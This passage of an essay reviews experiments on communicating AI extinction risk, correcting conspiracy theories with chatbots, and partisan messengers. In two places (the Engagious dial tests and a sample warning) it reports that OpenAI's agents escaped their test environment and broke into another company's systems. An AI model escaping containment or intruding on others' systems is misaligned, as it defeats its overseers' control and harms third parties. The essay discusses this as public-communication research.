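The same has happened, but faster, with the fear that AI will end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in the recent poll, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Liberals had been 3 points less likely than conservatives to be concerned, and became 17 points more likely. Since concern had not been growing among conservatives, Trump didn't need to talk them out of it.

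The two issues also differ in who opposes regulation. Oil and coal companies spent years resisting limits on emissions, and Republican voters in producing states had jobs to lose. With AI, some industry leaders are asking for a slower pace, and many Republicans live near a proposed data centre they don't want. The president has also sent his supporters mixed messages. In the same month as his posts calling the danger invented, he met several technology leaders at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, according to ABC News.

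## Experiments on messages, messengers and corrections

Polls couldn't separate the effect of Trump's posts from the effect of the warnings he was answering, but an experiment could. Researchers have run experiments on warnings about AI and on corrections of conspiracy theories, but have done much less work on who delivers the message.

### Warnings about extinction

Critics often say that extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, a second read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times,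 so they differed in content but had much the same tone.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms didn't consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict. But that result narrowly missed significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests they ran, and there was no such drop in the larger third experiment.

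People can evidently worry about both, but legislators and funders have to divide limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, points out that these experiments do not settle whether extinction warnings distract institutions.

A longer encounter may change views more than five headlines, which produced a small shift of a quarter of a point. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard, followed by a 35-minute conversation in which the physicist Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him, and then audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after. Respondents estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or a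 similarly permanent loss of power if companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from about 50% to about 70%.

The median exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the middle person moved up by one. The mean rose by only 6.4 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed where they were. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the average shift falls to

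6.4 × 89 ÷ 129 ≈ 4.4 points

The attendees had chosen to go to a talk with "everyone dies" in the title. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The study had no control group, one of the researchers was the speaker, and people who have just heard an hour of argument may feel some pressure to agree with it. The breakdown by prior knowledge is more useful. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs and 2 lowered it. A public event seems likely to matter most for newcomers, though sceptical newcomers probably would not have attended.

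### Which warnings suit which party

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a commercial message test by the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, and the agency Blue State. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans repeatedly saw four of 18 messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

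Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public", but their method can't show that because it only ranks messages against each other. Even if all 18 messages had made people more willing to act, one theme would still have come last. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines did change what people thought about catastrophe. The ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues does suggest that a one-sentence message should probably not be about extinction.

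The June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, also suggests that security appeals to Republicans. They were more likely than Democrats to support export controls on AI (72% to 61%) and national-security testing (65% to 56%), while Democrats were more likely to support government-led safety standards (67% to 61%). But the poll had only about 339 Republicans. Scaling up its published margin of error, and assuming a similar number of Democrats, the margin on a gap between the parties is

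4.2 × √(1,007 ÷ 339) × √2 ≈ 10 points

so only the gap on export controls is clearly more than luck. Mandatory safety testing before release had the same support in both parties, 72%.

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the July script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives didn't. For August, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

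This is the most practical finding from the message tests, but also one of the least certain. Engagious gives no sample size and doesn't say who paid for the work. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds. The August version, for example, admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction, and called AI dehumanising instead of saying it makes people dumber. Any of these changes could have helped. Still, it makes sense that a conservative who distrusts technology executives would be more impressed by something that happened than by an executive's opinion.

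In both the July and August rounds, conservatives were warier of "more regulation" than of specific rules, such as a duty to report incidents. Some liberals in the August round doubted that anyone would enforce the rules. Participants in the July round supported the proposed rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so a campaigner who only wants those rules may not need to convince anyone that extinction is a risk.

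### Talking people out of a conspiracy theory

Many psychologists have thought that people believe conspiracy theories because the theories meet a need, such as a need for certainty. If so, facts would not change believers' minds. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were too general. Believers often know a lot of supposed evidence, and each relies on different parts of it.

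Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory, and participants rated their belief in the summary from 0 to 100. The model then tried to refute each person's reasons over three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes in total. A control group talked to it about a neutral topic. Two experiments included 2,190 believers in total.

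In the first, belief fell by 21% among people who discussed their theory and by 1% in the control group, a difference of 16.8 points. Those figures imply that the average believer went from about 82 to about 65, still leaning towards the theory. About 27% ended up below the midpoint, compared with 2% of the control group. Two months later the effect had not measurably faded. The table shows how much more belief fell than in the control group.

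| Group | Extra fall in belief, in points |
|---|---:|
| First experiment | 16.8 |
| Second experiment | 12.3 |
| Additional sample of less attentive survey-takers | 11.0 |
| Believers in COVID-19 theories | 11.8 |
| Believers in fraud in the 2020 election | 10.6 |
| People with minimal trust in AI (median estimate) | 9.8 |
| The most conspiracy-minded tenth | 9.1 |
| People who called the theory extremely important to them | 5.8 |

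Facts can help, even with committed believers. Checking the electricity figures in Mike Adams's theory about data centres addresses his evidence, while calling the theory absurd ignores it.

The method seems to work even when people don't know they are talking to a machine. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment in which 955 people with a conspiracy belief or another unfounded belief talked to an AI model that argued against it. The researchers told some participants that it was an AI tool and others that it was a human expert, and belief fell by similar amounts in both groups. If half the participants saw each label, the experiment could have missed a difference smaller than about a fifth of a standard deviation, so either label may still have a modest advantage. The result suggests that a well-informed and patient person could also reduce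 these beliefs, although few people have the facts about every theory ready.

*Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* tested a gentler approach than refutation. Its chatbot offered no facts, but asked people why they believed a conspiracy theory and what doubts they had. Their belief weakened, as it did when people wrote down their doubts without a chatbot. But reflection weakened ordinary beliefs, such as the belief that spicy food is good for the metabolism, about as much, and it had no detectable effect on the most conspiracy-minded people. A method that weakens beliefs whether or not they are true is a poor way to correct false ones, and it could just as easily weaken a sound belief about AI risk.

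Another approach, often called prebunking or inoculation, is to warn people before they meet a false claim. When researchers had an AI model write such warnings about false election rumours, the warnings reduced people's confidence in the rumours. They also raised confidence in the election itself, though that gain was smaller after the vote. Prebunking requires knowing which rumour is coming. This is partly possible for rumours about AI, because people have already accused a hidden elite of being behind 5G, vaccines and data centres. A general warning to watch out for people spreading fear about AI would be a mistake because it would also cast doubt on honest claims about risk.

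### When the theory is about AI

A chatbot is an awkward choice for correcting someone who believes a hidden elite controls people through AI, because the believer sees the chatbot as part of the plot. No published experiment seems to have studied such believers separately. Costello and colleagues found that chatbot conversations had smaller effects on people who distrusted AI or institutions, and a believer in an AI plot probably distrusts both. The median estimate for people with minimal trust in AI was still substantial, at 9.8 points, but most of them presumably believed conspiracy theories about subjects other than AI.

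In experiments described by Stanford University (2025), people were more receptive to arguments against their own position when they thought an AI had written them. That advantage might disappear if the argument is about AI, because people would no longer see the AI as neutral. The reputation of chatbots can also be damaged quite easily. When researchers warned Americans about bias in chatbots before a short conversation with ChatGPT, the strongest warning made the conversation 28% less persuasive.

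Believers also have to agree to talk. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine that a campaign they disagreed with wanted to discuss an issue they cared about. They varied whether the campaign would use a human or an AI chatbot, and whether it aimed to inform or to persuade. On seven-point scales, Americans rated the chatbot 0.58 points less acceptable than the human, and rated the organisation behind it 0.55 points less favourably. British results were similar.

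On average the chatbot didn't make people less willing to take part. But in the United States its effect depended on how risky people thought AI was. For someone one standard deviation (1.32 points) above the average on perceived AI risk, the expected effect on willingness is

0.02 − 0.15 × 1.32 ≈ −0.18

which is small. The same person's wish to avoid future contact with the campaign would rise by about 0.64 points because of the chatbot, compared with 0.12 for someone equally far below the average. Participants only imagined the conversation, so their real behaviour might differ. Fear of AI also isn't the same as belief in a plot. These results nevertheless suggest that a safety group should send a person to talk to people who fear AI. Passing a chatbot off as a human would be worse than either, since anyone who found out would have good evidence that the group deceives people.

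### Who delivers the message

When Barber and Pope told Republicans where Trump stood on a policy, many moved towards his position. A Republican senator or a pastor may likewise be a better messenger on AI to their own side than a scientist is. However, there seems to be no published experiment that attributes the same warning about AI to someone from the participants' own party or faith and to someone else.

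Toscano and Stone came close to testing the effect of a messenger. They showed voters statements about AI without saying who had made them, and 60% agreed with a passage in which Pope Leo XIV asks builders of AI to "cultivate moral discernment". Only 38% agreed with Altman that AI will bring enormous gains through science, and 32% agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation. These answers measure the appeal of the words, and the Pope's passage is easier to agree with than Andreessen's because few people oppose moral discernment. Adding the Pope's name for a random half of the sample would show whether it raises agreement among Catholics and whether it lowers agreement among other voters.

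*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of speakers who don't say what people expect of their party on general political issues. In the study, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each discussed an issue of their choice with a chatbot that presented itself as a supporter of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them. Compared with talking to an ally who agreed, talking to an opponent who agreed reduced affective polarisation, or how much warmer people feel towards their own party than towards the other, by 11%. Talking to an ally who disagreed reduced it by nearly 7%.

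Participants' own positions didn't change. After a month, the only remaining effect was that people who had talked to a disagreeing ally still saw their own party as further from them on the issue. Talking to a disagreeing ally had also reduced affective polarisation, mainly by making people like their own party less.

This suggests that unexpected messengers may be of limited use on AI. A Republican who hears Steve Bannon call for regulation, or a Democrat who hears Josh Hawley criticise AI companies, may stop seeing the issue as the other party's cause. But the experiment gives no reason to expect that the listener will then think losing control of AI is more likely. The effects also faded quickly, so one speech would probably not be enough.

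*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026) registers an experiment on whether opinions of AI change when people first reflect on their economic or cultural identity. With 600 to 800 participants, the experiment can reliably detect only fairly large differences between identity groups, of about half a standard deviation, so a finding of no difference wouldn't rule out smaller ones.

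### A warning rewritten

A short warning about loss of control might read like this invented example:

> AI is slipping out of control. The people building it know it could kill us all, and they won't stop. Wake up before it's too late.

It contains a risk claim, but most of it is about unnamed people who knowingly endanger everyone, and "wake up" implies that the truth is hidden. A reader could easily take it for a conspiracy theory, or come to believe one because of it. Here is another version:

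> In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their closed test environment and broke into another company's systems. Some researchers fear that more capable systems could permanently escape human control, and even cause human extinction. Others think that very unlikely, and nobody can calculate the odds reliably. OpenAI's managers decide what to build and when to release it. They are under pressure to move fast because they compete openly with other companies for customers and investors. Congress could require independent tests before companies release their most powerful systems. You can ask your representatives whether they would vote for that.

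The second version covers who decides and why they might take risks. Both facts are public, so a reader can understand how a company could do something dangerous without imagining a plot. It opens with a real incident because Engagious found that this persuades better than an executive's opinion. It also includes the uncertainty and ends with something a person can do. The request is for a specific rule that both parties supported in the AI Policy Institute's poll.

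Nobody has tested the other changes in the new version. Admitting that the odds are unknown may reassure some readers more than it should. Naming OpenAI's managers also gives suspicious readers a small group with a motive, so they need only assume secrecy to have a conspiracy theory. The new version is also four times as long, which is a drawback on a poster.

A harder problem is that the second version still describes a machine acting on its own, against the wishes of the people running it. Zhao and colleagues found that people believed more in conspiracies about an app when they read that it acted without instructions or served someone else's interests. An AI system that escapes control has the first feature, and it also has the second if it is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers and users didn't intend. A writer can't leave out these features, because they make the system dangerous.

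Writers can avoid making AI sound like a plotter. "The agents broke into another company's systems" describes what happened, whereas "the agents conspired to escape" adds a motive that readers may take literally. According to the review of research on anthropomorphism, describing AI in human terms may make imagined machine minds more vivid, but researchers still need to test this. The problem is less serious than it sounds, because Zhao's participants mostly still rejected the conspiracy statements.

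An experiment could show whether naming the decision-makers helps. Researchers would describe an AI system as either autonomous or not, either name the people responsible for it or not, and then measure belief in risk claims and in secret plots separately. Suppose autonomy raises belief in plots by 0.5 standard deviations, and naming those responsible cuts that in half. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each of the four groups would need

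4 × (2.8 ÷ 0.25)² ≈ 500 people

or about 2,000 in total, which is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for any one of their experiments.

### Whether tailoring a message is manipulation

Some of the message research could be criticised as manipulative because it chooses messages to fit what an audience already fears. Trippenbach and colleagues propose mobilising people through worries about jobs and children to create "policy demand" for measures against AI's wider risks. Someone who signs a petition because of a story about a chatbot and a child may be helping a campaign whose organisers care mainly about extinction, and they can't judge that aim if nobody tells them about it. In that case, people who already suspect AI safety groups of a hidden purpose would be partly right.

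All speakers choose examples their listeners will understand, which is the usual defence of tailoring messages to different audiences. A campaigner can talk to parents about chatbots and to veterans about weapons without deceiving either group, as long as the claims are true and the campaigner really is concerned about both. But a selection of true statements can still mislead. A better test is whether the campaigner would be content for each audience to read what the others were told, and to know who paid for the message and which law it is meant to support. A message about children passes this test if the proposed law protects children, but not if the law only covers the training of very large models and the campaigner doesn't mention that.

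Engagious's script does fairly well on this test. It starts with jobs and children because listeners care about them, but then states the catastrophic risks openly and lists the rules it calls for. It would do better if Engagious said who commissioned it.

In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment, Americans found a conversation 0.87 points more threatening to their freedom when the campaign admitted that it wanted to persuade them. This gives campaigns a reason to describe persuasion as information. But the admission lowered Americans' willingness to take part by only 0.18 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

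The benefits of tailoring may be small. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared messages written for the individual, interactive chats and a single generic argument. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), the generic argument persuaded people about as well as the others in a sample of nearly 3,700 American adults. Costello's chatbot may have needed to tailor its replies because believers had given it particular evidence to answer. Most people have no theory about AI to refute, so a campaign could probably show them all the same text with little loss.
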